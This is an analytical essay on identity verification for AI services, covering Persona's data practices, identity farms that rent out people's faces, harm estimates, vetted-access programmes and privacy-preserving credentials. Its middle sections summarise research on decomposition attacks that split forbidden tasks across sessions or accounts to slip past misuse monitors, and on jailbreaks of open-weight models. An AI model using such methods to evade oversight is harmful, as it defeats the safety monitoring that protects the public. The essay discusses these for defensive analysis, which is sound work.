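A US agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, which doesn't by itself oblige the company to hand anything over. In national security cases, the government can demand the content of conversations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or use a National Security Letter to ask for limited information about who a user is. Anthropic reports these national security requests a year late and only as a range. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99 letters, orders and directives, so there may have been none.

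All of those requests came before the document checks. An agency that asked about an account in 2024 might have got little more than an email address and payment details, while an account that has since passed a check has a passport linked to it. This will never matter to most users, but it might matter a good deal to a journalist or an activist who could previously use Claude under an assumed name.

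### The complaints about Persona

In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible on a server address authorised for US government use. The files included code for 269 checks. According to Fortune, the software could compare faces with watchlists, search for negative news coverage of a person, and look for "politically exposed persons", meaning politicians and others whom banks watch for signs of corruption. *The watchers, pt. 2*, the researchers' own account on vmfunc.re, describes the find as 53 megabytes of source code and reports that Discord then ended its trial of Persona.

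Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, emailed the researcher within a day, and the two exchanged ten messages over four days. In March the company responded to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), saying that the files came from an isolated test environment and exposed no personal data, and that no customer used all 269 checks. It also denied working with any federal agency. That denial is compatible with the server address if Persona obtained the authorisation before it had a government customer.

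The researchers found code rather than users' documents, so the incident did not harm the people who had verified, but it was an awkward mistake for a company that people trust with their documents. The code showed what Persona's software can do, though not which checks Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered. Persona says its customers control how it handles and deletes data, so that question is for them. Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs but doesn't list the checks. If a provider did order the search for negative news, someone who shares a name with a convicted fraudster could fail verification without finding out why.

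Other critics object to Persona's investors. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, as Biometric Update reported. Owning shares in Persona doesn't entitle Thiel to see anyone's passport, and no evidence has emerged that he has. But users have no practical way to check how Persona treats their data, so many judge it by the people behind it.

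Anthropic replied to the complaints mainly by stressing that the checks affect few people. It has also promised not to train its models on identity data or share the data for marketing. These assurances address fears of mass collection but do little for someone who has already been asked to verify. The help page lists no choice of method for the identity check, unlike for the age check, so users who don't trust Persona may have to give up their account.

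## How much harm do the AI checks add, and how much do they prevent?

Most of the harm to honest users is easy to trace to the checks, because nobody would have sent Persona a passport for Claude if Anthropic hadn't asked for one. The harm to people who supply identity farms is harder to trace, because the farms already had customers. The crypto seller whom angelilu interviewed had been in the trade for five years, and iProov announced its discovery of a farm in Latin America 16 months before Claude's document checks began. How much the checks add to the suppliers' harm depends on how much AI users add to the demand.

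### Does demand from AI users create new victims?

Qian argues that every control the AI companies have introduced, from blocking countries to live face checks, has led to a business that gets around it, much as China's internet censorship created a thriving trade in VPNs. She expects buyers to reuse the faces for fraud. She also says the farms behind the resellers help sustain spam calls, phishing texts and loan fraud.

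The first part of this argument has good support, at least for phone numbers. The part about reusing faces describes a possibility, and Qian doesn't estimate how often it happens. But recruiters have a motive to reuse them. A recorded set of documents and a selfie sold for $12 in early 2025, and a passed Claude check costs about $50 in Russia, so a recruiter who films the person and sells the recording once could earn roughly a quarter more for almost no extra work.

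Another objection is that the same people would have sold their faces anyway. That depends on how many people are willing. If only a few are, AI resellers and crypto sellers compete for them, the price goes up, and hardly anyone new gets involved. If a recruiter can always find another person for $20, each extra AI account brings in somebody new. The reports from Indonesia and Russia, as far as they can be trusted, suggest that recruiters can, because many people in poor villages and on building sites need $20. By contrast, a passport scan stolen from a hacked loan app will circulate whether or not anyone wants a Claude account. The share of the harm that AI checks add is probably high for paid recruits and low for stolen documents, but nobody knows how many of each the resellers use.

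The third objection is that the demand comes from country limits, which a provider could drop while keeping its safety checks. The buyers whom researchers and journalists have described are mostly programmers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, not people it banned for dangerous requests. If Anthropic sold to China, most of its Chinese users could verify with their own passports.

That is probably right about most of the demand, but a country limit enforced only by a phone check would create demand for phone codes, not faces. Someone would go looking for a villager with a passport only if the limit and the face check were both in place. Qian writes that Chinese developers are short of money and now use resellers to save it as well as to get access. A reseller who charges a tenth of the official price would therefore keep some customers even if Anthropic opened in China, though the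 reseller could then look for account holders closer to home. Anthropic also defends its country limits on security grounds, so it would not accept that they are separate from its safety rules.

### A rough estimate

The objections can be put into a simple formula:

added loss = N × s × p × L

Here N is the number of identities that people buy for AI accounts in a year, and s is the share of them that nobody would otherwise have sold. The chance that someone later uses such an identity for fraud is p, and L is the average loss when that happens, whoever bears it.

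Nobody has measured any of the four for AI accounts. Both sets of inputs in this table are invented.

| | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, identities bought in a year | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| s, share not otherwise sold | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| p, chance of later misuse | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| L, average loss | $250 | $1,500 | 6 |
| Added loss in a year | $250 | $24 million | 96,000 |

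In the low case, the checks lead to one extra fraud a year, with a loss of $250. In the high case, they lead to 16,000. N affects the loss most. Raising only N from its low value to its high one increases the low-case loss to $25,000, while raising only p increases it to $5,000, only s to $2,000 and only L to $1,500.

The total therefore depends most on the number of identities, and the companies could do more to narrow down that number than any other input. Anthropic presumably knows how many accounts have passed a document check, and it could publish how many of those it later closed for resale. That count would miss resellers Anthropic hasn't caught, but it would be much better than a guess that could be off by a factor of 100.

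The estimated harm from one more borrowed identity does not depend on N. It is 25 cents in the low case and $240 in the high case, and the chance of misuse accounts for more of that difference than any other input. Measuring that chance would mean finding people who had been recruited and checking a year or two later for loans and accounts they didn't recognise. No company has an obvious reason to pay for such a study.

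On the same numbers, a $20 payment covers the recruit's expected loss only if the chance of misuse is about 1.3% or less, assuming misuse costs her $1,500 on average. At a 20% chance, her expected loss is $300. Often, though, a lender or a scam victim would bear part of the loss, so she could come out ahead at their expense.

An average can also hide a few very large losses. The service that laundered ransomware proceeds moved roughly €56,000 for each identity it held, and a handful of identities used that way would outweigh thousands of small loans. But the ransoms had already been paid, and the launderers would surely have found other accounts, so little of that money would count as added loss. The formula also leaves out harms without a price, such as a migrant worker's interview with the police.

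### Does blocked crime usually move elsewhere?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested the common objection that security measures only push the problem elsewhere. It reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder to commit or less rewarding, for instance with better locks. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the 574 observations, and the benefit spread beyond the measure's target in 27%. Where crime did move, the harm tended to be smaller than the measure's benefit.

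These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or a spill-over. Many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to give a confident answer, and most didn't allow a comparison of how much crime moved with how much the measure prevented.

The review is a good reason not to assume that every blocked user returns through an identity farm. It fits the bank results from Thailand and Vietnam, where reported fraud fell a good deal even though some of the harm reached shopkeepers and hired account holders. It is less useful for predicting what happens with AI accounts. Unlike a burglar stopped by a better lock, who creates no business for anyone else, a programmer who gives up at a selfie check may pay a reseller, whose supplier then has a reason to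 recruit one more person.

The checks might also prevent fraud elsewhere. Persona verifies identities for companies in many industries, so learning to recognise a recruit's face through Claude might help it stop a fraudulent account at a bank. Neither Persona nor Anthropic has reported this happening.

### Why monitoring needs a stable identity

The checks could also prevent harm, and the best safety argument for them concerns misuse that no single conversation reveals. In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses his case to introduce decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless.

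The team produced 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The score rose to 50.6% when a small model with no safeguards split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to GPT-5 and combined the replies. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the jump from 1.3% overstates the attack's effect, but GPT-5 clearly supplied knowledge that the small model lacked.

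A monitor that reads each request separately has little evidence to judge by. The team therefore kept a record of each user's 30 most suspicious requests and had a second model judge them together. This raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attacker could still lower the score by hiding the harmful requests among many harmless ones. The method also relies on the provider being able to trace all the requests to one user.

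Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found a similar weakness when they tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using the steps towards a phishing kit and a petrol bomb. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when the steps came in sequence in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Spreading out the work did not meaningfully raise the success rate against two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

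The detector keeps a list for each user ID of the components that user has obtained, such as a fake login page or code that sends emails. It raises an alarm when the list covers enough of a known type of attack. Nothing comes off the list, so waiting a month or asking hundreds of harmless questions doesn't help the attacker.

Resold accounts undermine this kind of detector in two ways. When dozens of strangers share an account, their components all go on one list, which could set off the alarm even if none of them is building anything. When a reseller spreads one customer's requests over many accounts, each list is short and the alarm may never go off. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker doesn't divide the work among accounts, and leave that problem for later research.

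Some monitoring works without a stable identity. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across many users' conversations, and Qian writes that it exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. She expects it to be much less useful against attackers who deliberately make the stages of an attack look unrelated.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that divided hacking tasks among agents in separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. To detect such attacks, they built a monitor that groups similar requests from all users. When enough mildly suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model reads them together.

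The improvement depends on how much harmless traffic surrounds the attack. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of the attacks, compared with 75% for the ordinary monitor. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8%, compared with 55%. At that setting it also refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations, or about 400 out of 27,200. A real provider probably has far more harmless traffic than that, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. The researchers write that the method does not solve the problem. But testers who kept retrying an attack under new user IDs became easier to catch, which is partly what a passport check is for.

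Other monitors can detect misuse from a single session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to read a model's internal signals as it works. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. This is a strong result, but it is for misuse that shows up within a session. Flagging one harmless session in 20 would also annoy many security professionals, though an identity check could let a provider exempt those it has vetted.

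None of these monitors uses a name or a passport. They need to link a user's requests, which an ordinary account does until the user opens another one. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker could keep changing accounts. But they say that each new account costs something, that the switching may itself look suspicious, and that providers may want to make disposable identities harder to obtain, for example through stronger identity or payment checks. As evidence that action against accounts works, they cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. Anthropic didn't say how the spies divided the work among those accounts, so the case doesn't show how well bans work against people who keep changing accounts.

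### One account or twenty thousand

A verified identity costs about $50, so a document check is no obstacle to someone who needs a single account for a serious attack. Making accounts hard to replace doesn't change this much. If an attack has ten components and a monitor flags any user who has collected five, an attacker could stay below the limit by using three accounts, which would cost $150. The provider might still catch the attacker in other ways.

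If the provider instead finds and bans accounts within a week, an attacker who always needs one working account would have to buy 52 identities a year, for $2,600. A network that runs 20,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic described in February, would need more than a million identities a year, for $52 million. It would probably run out of recruits before money, especially if each person could verify only once. SIM farms don't have this problem because they can spread the cost of one number over many accounts and platforms.

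Document checks are therefore much better suited to stopping large-scale distillation, spam and resale than to stopping a careful terrorist. They also cut off many people who do no harm. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 blamed Chinese entities for copying American models through tens of thousands of accounts, but Qian argues that the laboratories are only a small part of the market for such accounts.

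The checks might also deter careless people who would misuse a model under their own name, though nobody has measured this. The Las Vegas bomber doesn't seem to have tried hard to hide what he was asking, and a monitor that linked his questions might have flagged him without checking his identity.

For bulk operators such as resellers, the benefit and the added harm of a check both depend on whether the operator gives up or pays people to pass it. If the operator pays, the check has failed to keep it out, and the people it recruits take on the risk. If a document check reduced a network of 24,000 fake accounts to 2,000 accounts in real people's names, it would prevent 22,000 accounts but involve up to 2,000 people who weren't involved before. A check that raises costs a little may prevent less abuse and add more harm than one that makes the business unprofitable, because most operators would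 keep paying recruits.

### What open-weight models leave for a check to protect

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, without an account that the developer could ban. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared such models with the best closed ones for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Of the open-weight models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu did best at cybersecurity, scoring about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

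Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model released in October matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. So an identity check on a new model restricts access to its hacking abilities for about half a year, until a comparable model is available without one.

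The downloadable models are good enough to do damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested other open-weight models.

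Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users. That goes too far if defenders can make good use of six months. Anthropic first gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This identity-based restriction was apparently valuable, but Anthropic chose organisations it trusted, which is quite different from asking millions of subscribers for a selfie.

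Attackers may also have reason to misuse a company's hosted model after an equally capable one is free to download, because, as Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a provider offers faster hardware and better tools than most attackers have at home. Differences in cost weaken this argument. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

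AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity. In biology, the gap may be longer or shorter, and a delay of a few months could matter more or less than it does for software that a company can patch.

Open-weight models reduce the benefit of the checks more than they reduce the harm. A hacker can switch to a free model without using anyone's passport. But many Chinese programmers, who could download GLM or Kimi at home, still pay for Claude because they think it writes better code, so the demand for borrowed identities continues. The harm can also last longer, because the check protects each new model for some months, while a recruiter can keep a recording of somebody's face for years.

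The checks could still prevent more harm than they add. In the high case of the estimate, they add $24 million a year in losses. If a catastrophic attack would cost $10 billion, the checks would prevent as much harm as they add by lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.24 percentage points. In the low case, almost any reduction would be enough. But a group capable of a $10 billion attack is unlikely to be deterred by having to buy a $50 identity, and it could also wait for the next open-weight release. Whether the checks lower the chance by even 0.24 points therefore depends mostly on how many dangerous people are careless or in a hurry.

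## How should identity checks for AI safety be built?

The safety case for identity checks rests on a few AI abilities, such as attacking computer systems or working with dangerous microbes. Most of the people burdened by the checks only want a chatbot or a coding assistant. A provider can reduce the total burden considerably by being selective about whom it checks and what information it requires.

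### Should everyone face a check?

The narrowest design requires an identity check for access to a particular ability, rather than for an account. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 does more of that work, but only for users Anthropic has vetted.

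People outside the two fields lose very little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Security specialists probably lose much more, but Anthropic reports only Mythos's scores on its two cybersecurity benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how much more.

The design moves the burden from ordinary users to security researchers and biologists, who have to verify their identity or accept refusals. It also relies heavily on Fable's safeguards, because anyone who gets past them reaches the same underlying model without showing a passport.

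A provider that checked only these specialists would probably take away most of the identity farms' AI business, since the programmers who buy from resellers mostly want ordinary Claude. But it would also give up checks where they work best, which is against resale and the bulk copying of a model. Anthropic restricts Mythos and also asks some ordinary subscribers for a passport.

### Vetting professionals

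Vetted-access programmes ask about applicants' work as well as their identity, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder tests banks' defences for a living. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
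| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs something like a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published software flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An accreditation would be much harder for a recruiter to rent than a villager's passport.

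The lowest tier, Defense Access, is easier to abuse. An individual needs a photo ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of their security work, which a recruiter could write for them. This tier allows less than the other two, and Anthropic bans extortion and attacks that cause mass destruction of data in all three, but a borrowed identity would be most useful in this one.

OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, and then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The current tiers are Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals go through a document check with Persona and must protect their account with a hardware security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in.

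Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains why OpenAI wants both a document check and a hardware key. The document check connects a real person to the account once, and the key protects the account at each later login. A thief can steal a password remotely but can't copy the credential inside the key. One way stricter checks can hurt people who comply is by making their verified accounts worth stealing, and the key addresses that problem. It does little to stop people from selling their accounts, because they can mail the key to the buyer.

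These security measures burden the professionals in several ways. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back. Daybreak isn't available in every region. And after OpenAI fixed a fault in its own verification process, it took access away from some Daybreak Blue users, apologised for the error, and told them to apply again under the current rules with no guarantee of approval.

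Vetted users also give up some confidentiality. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though Anthropic lets some customers keep exemptions they already had. This matters for penetration testers, whose conversations may describe vulnerabilities in a client's network.

### Vetting the employer

OpenAI grants less restricted biology access only through approved institutions. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it considers an institution's biosafety, security controls and plans. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks anything it associates with weapons. Biologists apply through their institution's account representative, so an independent biologist has no representative to apply through.

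Anthropic delegates similarly in an ordinary subscription plan for scientists. It verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its researchers.

A single application can cover 75 people at the Red Team tier, and only the applicant has to show an ID, so most users don't have to send their documents to an AI company. The employer already knows the other 74. Anthropic asks the employer to confirm that it runs background checks, uses company-controlled devices and replaces API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

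Freelancers and newcomers can't apply for the two upper tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show that it registered at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work. A good tester in a country where certification costs a month's wages would struggle to meet that standard.

Institutions can also be fronts, like the Vietnamese shell companies, and fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's pathway for educational accounts. A university's name is therefore weak evidence unless somebody checks that the applicant works there. Such checks are feasible for small programmes like Mythos, to which about 200 organisations had access in June, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) appeared. Checking every ordinary subscriber as carefully would be far more expensive.

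### Selling the patch instead of the model

A provider can avoid judging users at all by restricting what they receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can steer the model. The company's Claude Security product instead runs Mythos in the background. Customers point it at a codebase and receive a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos for a working attack.

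Security firms can build similar products, or have their own staff use Claude and send the client a finished report. A hospital that buys the report doesn't need to be vetted, because the firm that operates the model goes through vetting instead. However, customers can get only what the product's designers planned for.

Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much risk this arrangement removes. It surely removes some, but attackers can also use a list of weaknesses, and even a fix shows where the weakness was. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox's fixes. The arrangement is therefore safest when customers can scan only their own code, as Anthropic intends.

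### One check or several?

The cost of a repeat check to a reseller depends on whether the reseller can still reach the original person. If not, a monthly face check means buying a new $50 identity each month, which adds 25% to the cost of a $200 subscription. If the reseller can reach the person and pays the roughly $20 offered on a Russian forum for a video check, the repeat adds only about 10%.

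Resellers therefore have a reason to keep recruits nearby. Few could afford dormitories like those of the Vietnamese gangs, but a provider planning very frequent checks should consider how the checks would affect the person in front of the camera.

Honest users lose time at each check, and the provider has to keep some record of their face for comparison. Checking again only when something about the account changes would spare most of them repeat checks. For example, an account that moves to a new country and a new device an hour after verification looks as if it has been sold. But it might belong to someone who verified at the airport before a flight, so the provider should ask for another check before banning anyone on such signs.

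### Watching what an account does

Soon after OpenAI's identity checks began, the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that the checks verified organisations rather than individual users. She thought that preventing misuse required profiling how people behave. The monitors that Brown and colleagues and others have tested do roughly that, and they work on any account that stays in use, whatever name is on it.

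Monitoring what users do gives no one a reason to use another person's face to pass a check, and it lets activists keep using assumed names. The drawback is that software reads everyone's conversations and flags some innocent people. Anthropic is preparing a version for businesses in which automated monitoring runs on conversations stored in the customer's own systems, so Anthropic doesn't need to keep a copy.

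Monitoring can't stop a banned user from opening a new account, so a provider that wants to exclude people permanently needs a way to recognise them.

### Proving one fact and nothing else

A service can recognise a user without knowing their name. Claude's age check already limits what Anthropic learns, since Yoti examines the user's face or ID and reports only a pass or a fail. But the user still has to trust Yoti to delete that data.

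Cryptography can remove some of that trust. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, combines existing techniques into a system in which a website learns that a real person is visiting and learns nothing else:

1. The person shows a digital identity document to an issuer, an organisation that websites trust. The issuer checks that the document is genuine and still valid.
2. The person's browser makes up a random number, called a token, and scrambles it before sending it to the issuer.
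3. The issuer signs the scrambled number without being able to tell what the original was.
4. The browser unscrambles the result and now has a valid signature on the original token.
5. When a website asks for proof, the browser hands over the token and its signature. The website checks the signature with a key the issuer has published and rejects any token it has seen before.

An example with small numbers shows why steps 3 and 4 work. Suppose the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Both sides divide the result of every calculation by 33 and keep only the remainder. The browser picks 5 as its token and 2 as its scrambling number.

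| Step | Calculation | Result | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser scrambles the token | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 | Issuer |
| Issuer signs | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 | Issuer |
| Browser unscrambles | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 | Website |
| Website checks | 14³ = 2,744 | 5, which matches the token | Website |

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website has seen 5 and 14. A different token with a different scrambling number could also have produced the 7, so the issuer and the website can't link the signing to the visit even if they share their records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which stops anyone from working out the secret number.

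An issuer that signs tokens only for adults gives websites proof that a visitor is over 18. Limiting people to one account also requires a limit on how many tokens each person can get. If each issuer signs at most *k* tokens per person in a given period, the number of identities a person can have on a website is at most the sum of the *k*s of all the issuers it accepts. For example, if a website accepts three issuers that each sign one token per person, the same person could appear as three different visitors.

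These tokens have a serious drawback for AI safety. Two tokens from the same person can't be linked, so a provider that bans a user can't recognise them when they return with a new token. If each session began with a new token and no lasting account, a monitor also couldn't connect a user's suspicious requests over several weeks.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that suits bans better. An issuer gives each eligible person one credential, for instance one per tax number. The person's device uses it to produce an unrelated pseudonym for each website, which stays the same whenever the person returns. An AI provider could permanently refuse a banned pseudonym and let a monitor follow it, without learning whose it is. Porcelli's plan for a later version also includes a pseudonym for each site, but it changes every period, so a ban would expire with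 it.

With either system, hackers who broke into a contractor like Discord's would find no passports. The issuer would still know who had enrolled, but a government that issues the credentials already has those records.

### Objections to personhood credentials

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists general objections to systems that prove someone is human. No single proof works for everyone, since some people have no irises to scan. Consent means little if there is no practical way to opt out. Biometric errors can be permanent, because someone the system wrongly rejects can't change the trait it scans.

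Adler and colleagues propose credentials that don't have to be biometric, which addresses part of this problem. They acknowledge other risks, including that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. They suggest having many issuers, so that a person refused by one can go to another. But each extra issuer also lets everyone hold one more identity, so a provider has to choose between excluding more honest people and admitting more duplicate accounts.

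People without documents could ask others to vouch for them. According to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper with nearly the same title, BrightID and Proof of Humanity already work that way. Both systems are small, though, and Adler and colleagues say Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

### Why the proofs don't stop renting

A personhood credential shows that a person agreed to vouch for an account, which is also true when someone rents out their credential. Porcelli concedes that his system can't distinguish a token that its owner sold from one that its owner gave to their own software. It can only limit how many identities each person has to sell.

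Idena, a cryptocurrency project, checked that its members were human by having them all take a test at the same time. The test worked and the members were real people, but the system had few independent users. By May 2022, according to research that Porcelli cites, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and most of the groups behind them were run by "puppeteers", who at best paid members for access. Adler and colleagues similarly warn of "authentication farms" if people can lend credentials in secret.

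A renter would be better off in some ways than a person who passes Claude's check for money today. The recruiter wouldn't need to photograph her passport or film her face, and so would have less to resell. If the buyer planned an attack, the police wouldn't find her name on the account, but they also wouldn't find a witness who could lead them to the recruiter.

She would be much worse off if the recruiter kept the phone that holds her credential. The EU's planned wallet can store an identity card, a driving licence, a disability certificate and education records, and whoever controls it might be able to use them all.

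Researchers have proposed ways to discourage renting. In one, a seller who helps a buyer use a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. Porcelli notes that this isn't part of any standard. It would probably deter careful people, but the penalty would fall on the seller, who is often the poorest person in the trade and the least likely to have understood the risk.

### Europe's wallet is late

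EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 countries had done so. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, who said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that using the wallet will be optional.

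The wallets won't immediately support one account per person either. Under the current plans, a user can hold several pseudonyms at the same service, or delete one and get another, so a banned user could return. Limits on this are required but not yet implemented. If a wallet shows the same signed document to two websites, they can also tell that it's the same person. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a website confirm that someone holds a valid document without seeing it, would prevent this. Porcelli found that they are optional in the reference software and switched off in the reference app.

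*One wallet, 27 systems* (Euronews, 2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards for the EU's digital identity wallet aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI refuse digital IDs for identity verification, so a European with a working wallet would still need a plastic ID card or a passport.

Even a finished wallet would exclude anyone who lives outside the EU or has no suitable phone. If a provider accepted only European wallets, identities would probably become more expensive, and recruiters would look for poor people in Europe instead of Sumatra.

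### Should the same check enforce country limits?

A provider could separate its safety check from its country limits. For example, Persona would tell Anthropic only that the user is a real person with no earlier ban, not the user's nationality. Anthropic would enforce its country limits through payment details and IP addresses, as it could before the document checks.

A Russian emigrant in New Zealand could then verify his identity without fearing that his passport would count against him. A programmer in Moscow who evaded the location check could verify with his own passport and would have no reason to pay for a Tajik builder's, but he would be using a service that is supposed to exclude him. Separating the two checks therefore protects the people whose identities others borrow, but it weakens country limits, which Anthropic regards as a safety measure in their own right. Separation would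 also be impossible under an order like the US directive of June 2026, which was based on nationality.

Anthropic's help page is ambiguous about whether verification data can be used to enforce country restrictions. In one place, Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are. In another, it says it also uses the data for its "legal and safety obligations," which could include country enforcement.

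Some excluded people could get lawful access without any change to the country limits. Most emigrants could do so by showing a residence permit or visa. People inside a barred country are harder to help. After the export-control suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved it, and a government could in principle approve particular hospitals or universities abroad in the same way. That would help a cancer researcher in Tehran more than a freelance programmer in Shenzhen, who would probably keep buying from a reseller.

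### Deletion, appeals and help for victims

Deleting ID images quickly protects users from theft, but a company that deletes everything can't recognize a passport it has seen before or review the images if a user appeals. A reasonable compromise is to delete the images once the appeal period ends and keep only a code computed from the document number. The code needs a secret key stored elsewhere, because passport numbers, like the Korean numbers that Sweeney and Yoo decoded, aren't random.

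An appeal is more useful when the provider has a deadline for answering it. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and lets anyone it turns down apply again after a week. Its identity-verification page offers an appeal form to people whose accounts it has closed, but sets no target for a reply.

A deadline for answering appeals probably wouldn't cost a great deal. Anthropic's users filed about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes, which is only a guess, roughly 65 full-time reviewers could keep up. Bulk account sellers would file more appeals if they expected quick answers, so more reviewers might be needed. Reviewers under time pressure might also reject difficult cases to meet the deadline.

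Victims of identity theft need a different kind of help, because they may have no account and may not know that one exists in their name. A provider could let anyone ask whether their document has been used to verify an account. If they didn't open the account, the provider could close it and let them verify their own. This is particularly important at OpenAI, which allows only one verification per person, so a thief could use up the victim's. To prove that the document is theirs, victims would have to send it to the company that had already accepted it from a thief. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's verification page describes such a service.

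The same process should cover people who sold their identities. Someone who expects a lifetime ban from verification has no reason to report the recruiter, much as British money mules stay silent for fear of losing their bank accounts. A provider might restore the right to verify only once, because some people would sell their identity, report the sale, and sell it again.

Providers could also publish how many farmed identities they find. Adler and colleagues recommend standard methods and independent audits for counting deceptive accounts on social media, and AI providers could do the same for farmed identities. Without an auditor, a company that looks hard for them would appear to have a bigger problem than one that doesn't look.

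### Who wants identity checks, and for what?

Some supporters of mandatory identity checks want to apply them to computing power instead of chatbots. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt the training of dangerous AI models worldwide. Sellers of advanced chips would have to verify who their customers are and check where the chips are after the sale, and regulators would audit the records. The paper compares the checks at the point of sale to payroll tax, which employers withhold before anyone can avoid it.

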